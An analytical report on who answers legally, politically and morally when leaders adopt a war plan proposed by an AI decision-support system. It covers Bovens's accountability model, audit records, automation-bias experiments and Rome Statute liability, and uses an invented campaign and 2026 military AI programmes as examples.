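# Who answers for a war plan made by AI: command responsibility and political accountability

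## What it means to answer for a war plan

Command responsibility and political accountability are two ways of making the people who direct a war answer for how it goes. Under command responsibility, a court can convict a superior who failed to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her control. Political accountability requires office holders to explain their decisions to a parliament or the public, which can judge them and impose consequences. Both took shape when people wrote the plans. Armed forces now use decision-support systems, software that gathers information and recommends options or plans but leaves formal approval to a person. Leaders may in time adopt a delegated strategy, a plan for a whole war or campaign that they choose mainly because an AI system proposed it. If such a plan ends in disaster, the leaders can deny responsibility because they did not devise it, and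 the engineers can do the same because the order was not theirs.

### Crime, office and blame

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things, and arguments about failed campaigns often slide from one to another.

Courts decide criminal liability. They judge a named person's conduct against an offence that the law had already defined, and the prosecution must prove every part of that offence, including the mental element, which is the knowledge, intention or carelessness required for guilt. The usual penalty is prison. A general who picks a hopeless plan and loses an army does not commit an international crime merely by doing so, though a national military code may punish neglect of duty.

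In politics, the judges are members of parliament, voters, party colleagues and, informally, the press. Their standard is much looser because nobody has to prove a mental element. They can ask whether the war was worth the lives and money it took, whether the government described it honestly, and whether anyone was supervising the generals. A minister can lose office over something she never knew about. The sanctions range from a hostile committee hearing to resignation or defeat at the polls.

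Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame, whatever a court or parliament decides. No institution is in charge of judging it. Victims, comrades, historians and the person concerned all do so, commonly by considering what the person knew or should have known and how much control they had. The sanctions are blame, remorse and perhaps a duty to make amends.

Legal and political judgments of a war plan can differ. A lawful offensive that wastes an army may bring down a government even if no one is prosecuted, and a commander may become popular after an unlawful offensive succeeds. British targeting doctrine partly separates the two judgments by assigning them to different advisers. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers the further question of whether to strike at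 all.

Courts and parliaments nevertheless do something similar when they call a person to account. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and reach a verdict. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine or a call to resign. Bovens wants a definition narrow enough that some arrangements fail to meet it. A ministry that publishes its strike statistics is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body can question it about them. A briefing is not enough either if it could have no consequences for anyone. The consequences must be possible, but they need not actually follow.

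Software cannot be the actor in this relationship. Bovens allows for organisations as well as individuals, but a program has no duty to explain itself and cannot suffer consequences. A forum may find a program's printed reasons for its recommendation useful, but some person or body still has to answer for them. An actor may also face several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum wants different information, applies its own criteria and may well reach its own verdict on the same conduct. Moral judgement fits the scheme less well, since nobody can summon a person before a conscience, and Bovens leaves that case to a footnote.

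### The treaties and the courts

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, bind every state. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflict, binds more than 170 states. It sets out the duty to take precautions and the duties of commanders. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not ratified it. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the settled practice of states, but governments dispute which rules those are.

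The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court in The Hague and defines its crimes. About 120 states belong, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Iran do not. Staying out protects a country's soldiers and leaders only partly, because the court can try them for war crimes committed on a member's territory, and the UN Security Council can refer a situation anywhere to the court. The court acts only where national authorities are unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute genuinely, so a country's own courts and courts martial come first. Much of the case law on the responsibility of superiors comes from older tribunals, especially those for Nuremberg, Tokyo, the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The International Court of Justice, also in The Hague, hears disputes between states and does not try individuals.

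None of these treaties mentions AI. According to Lyngaas's 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the law makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever the technology, and does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI.

### Strategy, and how much of it a machine can take over

Strategy concerns what a war is for and how force is supposed to achieve it, including whom to fight, what to risk, what to accept as success and when to stop. Operations are the campaigns that serve the strategy by arranging forces, supplies and battles across a region over weeks or months. Tactics concern single engagements, such as taking a ridge or striking a building. These levels overlap. For example, attacking the enemy capital's power supply is a strategic choice even if it appears in a document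 labelled a campaign plan, no matter who drafted it.

A plan's level matters because it affects what a leader can check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A staff officer can verify a machine's prediction that a bridge will carry a tank, but nobody can verify in the same way that a blockade will bring an enemy to terms within three months. Leaders learn whether that prediction was right only long after they have committed themselves.

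Delegation to a machine comes in degrees. In the mildest form, people make the plan, but the machine shapes what leaders see by sorting reports, ranking threats and marking the map. Even this can narrow a decision considerably. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, describes how AI systems that filter information and sequence options can constrain an adversary's choices and leave less room for political intervention. The War on the Rocks essay describes a "triage trap" on one's own side, in which the system determines which options a commander sees.

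Delegated strategy in the full sense begins at a further step, when the machine proposes a plan that leaders adopt. Leaders may rework the plan for a month or skim it for ten minutes before signing it, and the two can look much alike from outside. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported.

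At the far end, the machine revises and runs the plan while people can only stop it. Writing for Scale AI, a military contractor, Tadross and Jonker (2026) lean this way in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*. They foresee "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. People would move from "in the loop", where nothing happens until a person approves it, to "on the loop", where the machine acts unless a person steps in. The human contribution would then be a failure to object, which is harder to judge than a decision. Annett would add people "near the loop", who keep influencing the machine's framing, thresholds and intent as it works.

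### Military AI in late 2026

The best-documented system is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of a 2017 project to search drone video with software, and Palantir is now its main software supplier. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes a single interface that merges sensor and intelligence feeds and lets users identify targets, weigh responses and track results. One component proposes which weapons to assign to each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer told a House subcommittee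 that Maven gives decision-makers, from the operator at the front to the President, one shared display (Cameron Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Maven therefore already shapes the information that reaches the President.

American forces made heavy use of Maven in the war with Iran, which began with US and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. They paired it with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and the combination suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, which cites the Washington Post. Stanley has since credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Critics often cite a tempo of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, which the War on the Rocks essay converts into an average of about 86 seconds per decision. Because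 many officers work in parallel, that average does not measure how long anyone looked at a given target, though it does suggest there was little slack. The public still does not know whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the policy behind this tempo on 9 January 2026, when he signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Commanders are to build AI into military planning, and exercises that make no meaningful use of it face a budget review. New commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth judged that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network,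 is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

The official position is that people remain in charge. Lyngaas reports that Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This position agrees with Bovens's scheme and is clear enough about who must answer, but it does not establish how much the humans decide. The 2023 directive that the Pentagon cites requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves open what counts as appropriate. It also concerns weapon systems, and software that drafts a campaign plan is not a weapon.

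### Planning campaigns with AI

The most ambitious publicly known project of this kind is Thunderforge, which the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, launched in March 2025 with Scale AI in the lead. Its tools were meant to automate staff work, help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action, "always under human oversight", according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025). DefenseScoop (2025) lists campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment among the intended uses. The first trials were more modest. The Pacific command used the tools in Pacific Sentry, a tabletop exercise that Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) describes, and beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that the agents critiqued war plans and flagged weaknesses that human planners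 had missed. By October 2026 the Pacific and European commands were both using the technology. *Media Monitor* (2026), an item about a Scale AI e-book, reports that planning teams in a test finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require, before a course of action is chosen.

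The closest example of a machine drafting a campaign plan comes from US Space Command. *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (U.S. Space Command, 2025) describes how more than 70 leaders met for four days in November 2025 to prepare the command's 2026 campaign order. They started from five campaign objectives and the command's guidance, chose which documents to feed to three AI tools, and had each of four teams produce a tentative concept of operations. Staff members then verified the output, and the best of it was to go into the order. An organiser called the process "AI generated, human curated". The command set the objectives, and the AI tools generated possible ways to meet them.

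Other work is experimental. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action and is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The Army tried it in a large exercise in July 2026. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports on a first AI-enabled wargame experiment, which NATO held in November 2025.

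Most of the public record concerns targeting, including the user counts, strike totals and congressional questions. A much smaller part, largely prototypes, exercises and announcements, concerns operational planning. Almost none of it concerns strategy itself, and no public evidence shows a government adopting a war strategy mainly because a machine proposed it. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, still calls Maven "a tactical AI platform" on its website. When Stanley said in September that his job was "no longer just the tactical use cases", he went on to talk about supply chains for a fight of 90 to 180 days. Agent Network's scope also narrowed between the strategy document and the launch in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders options within seconds and doesn't mention campaign planning.

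An article in Military Strategy Magazine notes speculation that commanders will execute valid machine-made strategies they cannot understand. But it doubts that language models will suit planning at this level in the near term, and points to experiments at the US Army War College. Such doubts become outdated quickly because the models are improving so fast. The January strategy also has a classified annex with its own special initiatives, so public silence is weak evidence of what planners are doing.

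## Establishing who decided and how much the machine decided

An inquiry into a failed war plan has to begin by establishing who made each choice, what they knew at the time, and how heavily they relied on the machine. Outsiders seldom have these facts. It is usually easy to identify who signed the plan, but harder to identify who set the system's objectives or who removed a safer option before the signatory saw it. A court or parliament that doesn't establish these facts first may question the wrong people.

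### The example campaign

From here on, this report uses an invented campaign as its example. A government at war uses a decision-support system to plan how to force a ceasefire. The system proposes Plan A, which it estimates has a 70% chance of bringing a ceasefire within 60 days and would kill 1,500 civilians. For Plan B, which the military staff wrote, it estimates a 50% chance and 4,000 civilian deaths. Plan A includes cutting a city's power, and the staff cannot check the system's reasons for including this. A legal adviser warns that hospitals depend on that power. The minister approves Plan A after 40 minutes, and the prime minister tells parliament that it is the best plan available.

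No ceasefire follows. Reports of deaths in hospitals reach headquarters in week three. The minister learns of them in week four, and the strikes on the grid end in week five. The war lasts nine months and kills 6,000 civilians, 900 of them in hospitals.

The minister formally made the decision, but chose between two plans that the system had scored, one of which it had also produced. An inquiry would want to know whether the staff had made their own estimate for Plan B. If they had not, the system supplied both the favoured plan and the case against Plan B.

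### Six decisions and the records to secure

The approval is only one of at least six points at which somebody, or some piece of software, shaped the campaign.

| Decision | In the example campaign | Records to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | A ceasefire, and how soon | The instructions to the system, earlier drafts, the name of whoever settled them |
| Data | Information on the grid, the hospitals and the enemy | Inputs with sources and dates, the software version and its settings |
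| Options offered | Plan A at 70% and 1,500 deaths, Plan B at 50% and 4,000 | The full output, the stated confidence as leaders saw it, any ranges or caveats |
| Options dropped | Any plan that kept the hospitals' power on | Rejected options, with the person or rule that removed each |
| Approval | The minister's 40 minutes | Briefing papers, time spent, questions, dissent (including the legal adviser's warning) and the replies to it |
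| Continuation | Weeks three to five | Casualty reports with times of receipt, revised forecasts, each choice to go on or stop |

The choice of aims is easy to overlook because it comes before there is any plan to argue about. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) start the record at commissioning, when an organisation defines its problem and acquires a system, and continue it through to the investigation afterwards. They wrote about automated decisions in general, but their reason applies well to war. Faults often come from the purpose people gave a model or from what they assumed when they used it, and explaining how the model works will not reveal those faults. If a plan turns off a city's electricity, for example, the model may have done what it was asked, and the fault may lie with staff who asked only for the quickest ceasefire.

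Rejected options matter because a leader cannot choose a plan they were never shown. The system may have generated hundreds of variants and displayed one. Suppose the displayed plan scored 70%, and another that spared the hospitals' power supply scored 66%. Then a person or a ranking rule gave up the hospitals' power for four percentage points, and no elected official knew. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that AI-enabled systems can record the information they used and the options they rejected far more objectively than people do, which may help an inquiry.

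Investigators also need to know exactly which version of the software was used. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes organisations that cannot reconstruct which version was running when harm occurred, or who approved it, because the evidence is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. It proposes a tamper-evident record that keeps approvals and waivers, and the reasons for them, with the technical data. The Pentagon's haste to field new commercial models makes such a record more urgent. In a nine-month war, the version that produced the original plan could be several releases old by the end.

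Records are better evidence of a decision when they are made at the time. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which deals with smaller decisions such as the status of an image or a registry entry, requires that a reader can understand a decision from one record made when the decision was issued. A war plan is probably too complex for a single record, but it also needs records made at the time. A memo that an official writes after the hospital deaths is poor evidence of what anybody weighed before them. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording can itself make decisions hard to understand, while an incomplete record can suggest that the fault lies in the wrong place. Few of these records will exist unless someone ordered them before the war.

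### What a full log leaves open

Even if the government kept every record and an investigator could follow Plan A from the first instruction to the last strike on the grid, nobody would have answered for it. Filler describes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, as a forensic record, and warns against confusing it with accountability. The same difference arises in software engineering. According to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), one technical definition of traceability includes whether each part of a product establishes its reason for existing, but the traced record contains no judgment of whether it does.

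In the example, the log would contain the legal adviser's warning and the minister's signature, each with a time. Somebody with the authority to question the minister and act on the answer must judge whether the minister should have stopped to find out how long the hospitals could run on generators. A complete log in a ministry safe fails Bovens's test, and the similar one that Ojewale and colleagues use, because nobody has questioned the people it identifies.

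Officials can even use a log to avoid answering, by producing it as proof that they followed the procedure, but that is a good reply only to a question about procedure. In Filler's view, an audit trail is evidence for holding a commander to account and does not absolve the commander.

### Signs that an approval was a real judgement

An inquiry can ask whether whoever approved the plan could realistically have rejected it. That is easier to answer than how much of the decision was the machine's, which no one can express as a percentage.

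Under English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, an official with the power to decide may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely, and courts generally examine how the official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. Courts rarely review war plans this way, but the difference between taking advice and handing over the decision is still the one that matters here. The main evidence for it is how much time and information the person had, whether he or she had the power to refuse, and how often he or she used it.

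Forty minutes is too short to examine a campaign plan fully, although it is far longer than a commander may get to approve a target. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI-derived target recommendations that he or she must answer for but cannot fully audit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation regards an operator who must approve a thousand recommendations in a day as rubber-stamping. It contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly dismissed a false missile warning in 1983 and who had only one alarm to weigh. A campaign plan contains much more to doubt than a single alarm or target. In 40 minutes a minister can read a summary and ask about the hospitals, but nobody can examine a forecast of how an enemy government will react to a blackout.

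The figure for time spent reviewing each target should come from a log made at the time, because later accounts are unreliable. According to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each target produced by a system called Lavender. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports are probably wrong.

Information is harder to assess than time. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* quotes Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety audits, who argues that a person cannot sift through the thousands of data points behind a model's conclusion to check whether it is wrong. The staff are in this position with the blackout. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) also points out that language models accompany their advice with fluent explanations that make it more credible. Earlier research that it reviews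 found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when under mental load.

A minister who cannot check the system's reasoning can still check plenty of other things, including how many of its earlier 70% forecasts came true, what Plan A scores if the hospitals keep their power, and how long the generators last. A minister who asked nothing of this kind had very little basis for judging the system's number and recommendation.

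The minister had the formal power to refuse but may not have had the practical power. If the staff had already moved forces into place for Plan A, or had never worked out Plan B in enough detail to launch it, refusing would have caused a delay of weeks, and the 40-minute meeting was closer to a notification than a decision. Institutional habits can have a similar effect. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement may become procedural where people associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

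When there are many decisions, the rate of refusals is probably the best indication of how much the machine decided. If a system errs in one recommendation out of ten and an officer approves 498 out of 500, the officer can have caught at most two of about 50 expected errors. Ojewale and colleagues give a medical example in which a health system investigating delayed follow-ups needs to know how often clinicians accepted the software's draft with minimal edits. Ministers approve too few campaign plans for a rate to mean much, so an inquiry would have to examine what they changed in the plan and how the staff handled the system's smaller recommendations.

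However, rejecting a machine's output does not prove good judgement. Kahn and colleagues note that in 1988 the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

### How readily people defer to a machine

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people accept a machine's advice without scrutiny, though much writing on military AI assumes they will. Most of these experiments test something much simpler than a war plan.

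The largest study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could switch answers. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, compared with a peak of 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Confidence in their own skill also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

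People who know a little about AI seem to rely on it most, which is a concern when ministers have had only a briefing or two. But switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because the figures include people who sensibly gave up a wrong answer.

Kahn and colleagues separated good reliance from bad. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had some university education. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer without help.

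| Share of trials | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are shares of all the trials in the comparison. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. Military training may explain these differences, but the study cannot show that it does, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

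Experienced personnel may be warier still. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a replica of a real targeting system. The researchers set out to test fears of automation bias but found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), who co-wrote the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the algorithm did, and that more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limits. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes simulations in which people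 working closely with an AI aid did not necessarily give its data any weight.

Only Lushenko's work deals explicitly with strategic-level AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed a convenience sample of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Each officer rated nine scenarios in which features of an AI technology varied at random, including its precision, its autonomy and the civilian deaths that followed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Average trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

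The officers had to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". The scenario described features of the technology, such as whether it worked from the ground or the air, but did not include a strategy, despite the article's title. Lushenko argues that the officers' attitudes carry over from tactics to strategy, but suggests that sceptics add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

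A second survey at the same colleges came closer. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, compared a baseline group of officers with four groups that read about AI used for tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. Trust was 18.8% lower than the baseline for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. The officers also supported some uses they did not trust, chiefly tactical AI under machine oversight. So a commander's honest distrust of a system is weak evidence that he or she resisted it.

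It is unclear how much of this applies to the minister, who cannot recheck a forecast about an enemy government the way someone identifying an aircraft can look again at its wings and tail. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine never prompted them. Those errors are the most relevant when a plan that would spare the hospitals never appears on the list. They also cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with erratic ones, so a good record in the first months of a war could make the next mistake harder to catch. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the effect of generative AI on human decision-making in military planning as unexplored.

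An inquiry therefore has no good reason to presume that the minister deferred to the system, or to accept an official's assurance that a human decided. The experiments help identify what to look for, such as what the minister knew about the system's testing, but the inquiry has to use the records of that meeting to establish whether the minister deferred.

### What a bad result proves

Even after nine months of war and 6,000 deaths, we can't safely infer from the plan's failure that the system was bad, or from a bad system that the minister was foolish to trust it.

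A system is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Even then, three in ten of its "70%" plans fail. Suppose that before the war a sensible observer saw an 80% chance that the system was well calibrated, and a 20% chance that it was overconfident, so that its "70%" plans succeed only 40% of the time. The observer then learns that Plan A failed, and weighs the two explanations:

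- Well calibrated, and the plan failed: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Overconfident, and the plan failed: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

After one catastrophic failure, the observer's confidence that the system was well calibrated falls from 80% to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. The system was still probably well calibrated. A second independent failure would lower the observer's confidence to 50%, and a third to 33%.

Even a minister with real doubts about the system could reasonably have chosen Plan A, as this one did, judging only by the chance of a ceasefire. Allowing for a 20% chance that the system was overconfident, Plan A had a 64% chance of success on the same numbers (0.8 × 70% plus 0.2 × 40%). That is still higher than the system's 50% for Plan B, taken at face value.

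Past forecasts are much better evidence than the outcome of one war. Suppose the ministry had a record of twenty comparable forecasts of 70%, and only eight had come true. By the same method, the observer's 80% would have dropped to about 8% before anyone approved the plan. A minister who never asked for that record, or an official who had it and kept quiet, has more to explain than someone who backed a well-tested system and was unlucky. Forecasts from exercises would count for less, since an exercise is only a model of a war.

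The death toll needs similar care. Four times as many civilians died as the system forecast. If the forecast of 1,500 deaths was based on fighting stopping within 60 days, much of the excess is explained by the ceasefire not happening. An inquiry that counted the ceasefire and death toll forecasts as separate errors would then be partly counting one mistake twice.

The 900 hospital deaths are different because somebody had described the danger in advance, but they do not make the approval any worse. The approval must be judged on what was known, and what the minister could have found out, in those 40 minutes. A minister who dismissed the warning without asking about generators would have decided just as badly if the hospitals had had plenty of them and no patient had died. By week three the deaths were known, and people at headquarters knew about them a week before the minister did. Anyone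 who kept the strikes going with that knowledge was making a new decision, and had less excuse for relying on the original forecast.

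## Whether adopting or ordering the plan was a crime

A prosecutor has to match somebody's conduct to an offence, and neither losing a war nor choosing a poor strategy is one. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, said in 1945 that the wrong of Germany's leaders was "not that they lost the war, but that they started it" (reprinted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *UN Origins Project Series Part 5 Sharpening the Teeth of Peace*). Judges cannot stretch the list of crimes to cover a disaster, because Article 22 of the ICC's *Rome Statute* requires them to construe each crime strictly and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused.

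Criminal law covers the decision to start a war, if the war is unlawful, and the attacks that a plan calls for. Two war crimes matter most for a plan like the one in the example campaign, and a leader can commit both even while winning the war. The first is intentionally directing attacks at civilian objects. The second is launching an attack knowing that it will harm civilians to an extent clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.

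### Who counts as the author of a machine's plan

Article 25 lists the ways a person can be guilty of a crime under the statute. It covers only natural persons, so the court cannot try a program or the company that sells it.

The most direct way to become liable is to commit the crime, alone, jointly or through another person. Nerlich (2017) explains in *The Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability* that the court's judges treat someone as a principal if he or she had control over the crime, meaning the ability to frustrate it. A minister whose refusal would have stopped the strikes had that control, whether the plan came from a general or from software. The words "through another person" cover leaders who use other people, including innocent people, as instruments. Software isn't a person, so those words don't fit a leader who lets a machine direct the strikes. A prosecutor would hardly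 need them, though, since a court could treat the machine as the leader's weapon or tool.

A person is also guilty if he or she orders, solicits or induces a crime that then occurs or is attempted. A human strategist who talked a minister into unlawful strikes might be guilty of inducing them. If a machine proposed the strikes, there is no such person to prosecute, unless someone set the system up to produce such a plan. The minister who adopted the plan and gave the order is as exposed to prosecution as if a human had proposed it.

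Even a leader who counts as the plan's author must have the mental state the crime requires. Unless a particular crime has its own rule, Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". A leader who misunderstood the plan may lack that awareness, and whether trust in a machine can excuse the misunderstanding is a separate question.

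People who help can be guilty too, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. With an AI system, the possible helpers include the people who prepared its data and tested its output, but most of them will have had no such purpose. A last form of liability covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. They must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends the crime. The group must consist of people, so if the leaders had no criminal intention and the unlawful part of the plan came only from the machine, there was no common criminal purpose to contribute to.

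### Starting an unlawful war

Article 8 bis defines the crime of aggression as the planning, preparation, initiation or execution of an act of aggression by a person "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action. An act of aggression is a state's use of armed force against another state in breach of the United Nations Charter, such as an invasion, bombardment or blockade. The breach must also be "manifest" in its character, gravity and scale. This excludes minor border clashes, and many lawyers think it also excludes uses of force whose legality is open to reasonable dispute.

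Such disputes often concern self-defence, which the Charter allows if an armed attack occurs. Many states and scholars also accept force against an imminent attack. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, expect governments to use algorithms to estimate whether an attack is coming, whether peaceful means could stop it and how much force would be proportionate. They doubt that algorithms will reliably predict an attack. Machine learning works from correlations in past cases, and relatively few armed attacks have been recognised since 1945. A state may also mass troops as a bluff. When one algorithm's output becomes the input of the next, errors can accumulate, and leaders may formally decide on war while relying almost entirely on machine calculations.

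Deeks and her co-authors do not think this excuses a government. Other states and the public will not accept the explanation "We went to war because the computer told us to", and a state is responsible for its algorithms as it is for its human agents. It should test such a system before using it, know its limits and keep overseeing it. But state responsibility does not send anyone to prison. To convict a leader, a court has to examine what the leader knew.

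The Nuremberg tribunals set that standard high. In the Ministries case, a trial of senior officials, the judges required knowledge that the war was aggressive and held that suspicion was not enough. They acquitted Otto Dietrich, the Reich press chief, although they thought he probably had "a strong inkling" of what was coming. By that standard, a leader who attacks because a system given honest inputs estimated a 90% chance of enemy attack has a fair prospect of acquittal. The leader would lose that prospect by having the staff adjust the inputs until the system gave 90%, because the adjustment is evidence of knowledge.

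A culprit is harder to find if no one decides to go to war. Deeks and colleagues describe automated cyber defences that strike back at an attacker's systems, and warn that two states with such defences could enter an armed conflict before either government knew it. A prosecutor would have to prove that a leader knew, when deciding to deploy the system, that it would commit aggression. That seems close to impossible if the system was built for defence. Deeks and colleagues recommend limiting automated responses to the minimum needed to halt an attack until a person can take over.

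### Which courts could try it

Courthouse News reports that the International Criminal Court has never prosecuted anyone for aggression. Its jurisdiction over aggression is much narrower than over war crimes. If a member state refers the case or the prosecutor opens it, the court cannot try aggression committed by a non-member's nationals or on a non-member's territory. Member states can also opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression by a declaration. The UN Security Council can refer a case without these limits, but any of its five permanent members can veto the referral.

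*Iran war breaks UN Charter, strike on school shocking, UN probe says* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission condemned the American and Israeli attacks in the 2026 war with Iran, and Iran's retaliation, as contrary to the Charter. None of the three states belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the court could not try their leaders for aggression without a Security Council referral, even if its judges thought the breach manifest.

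The ICC Assembly of States Parties considered changing the rules at a special session in July 2025. Opinio Juris' *Crime of Aggression Negotiations Blocked by France, the United Kingdom, and Canada* (2025) says the aim was to align the court's jurisdiction over all four of its crimes. According to the American Society of International Law, the assembly did not adopt the amendment proposed by Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu. The assembly's resolution instead provides for a meeting in 2027 and another special session in 2029. For now, a leader is more likely to face an aggression charge in a national court, or in a tribunal set up for a particular war, than at the ICC.

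### Staff officers and industrialists after 1945

An AI strategist does work that a planning staff used to do, and courts have already decided whether a planning staff can be guilty of starting a war. After the main Nuremberg trial, American military tribunals in the same city tried other Germans. *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law* (Heller, 2011) examines the four cases in which prosecutors charged crimes against peace, as aggression was then called. The prosecutors won only five convictions, all in the Ministries case, and the tribunal later set aside two of them.

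In the High Command case, against senior German officers, the judges held that staff officers below the "policy level" do not commit this crime by planning campaigns or fighting them. The test was whether a person had the "power to shape or influence the policy of his State", whatever his rank. Telford Taylor, the chief prosecutor, thought the result inconsistent. The main tribunal had convicted Wilhelm Keitel, who in Taylor's view had little or no influence on strategy, but the High Command judges acquitted Admiral Otto Schniewind of this charge even though the naval staff he led had originated the plan to invade Norway and Denmark.

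Taylor's complaint about consistency is sound, but the rule is easy to apply to a machine's plan. The judges held the people who made the policy guilty of aggression, not the people who drafted the campaign. If software replaced the drafters, the policymakers would still be guilty.

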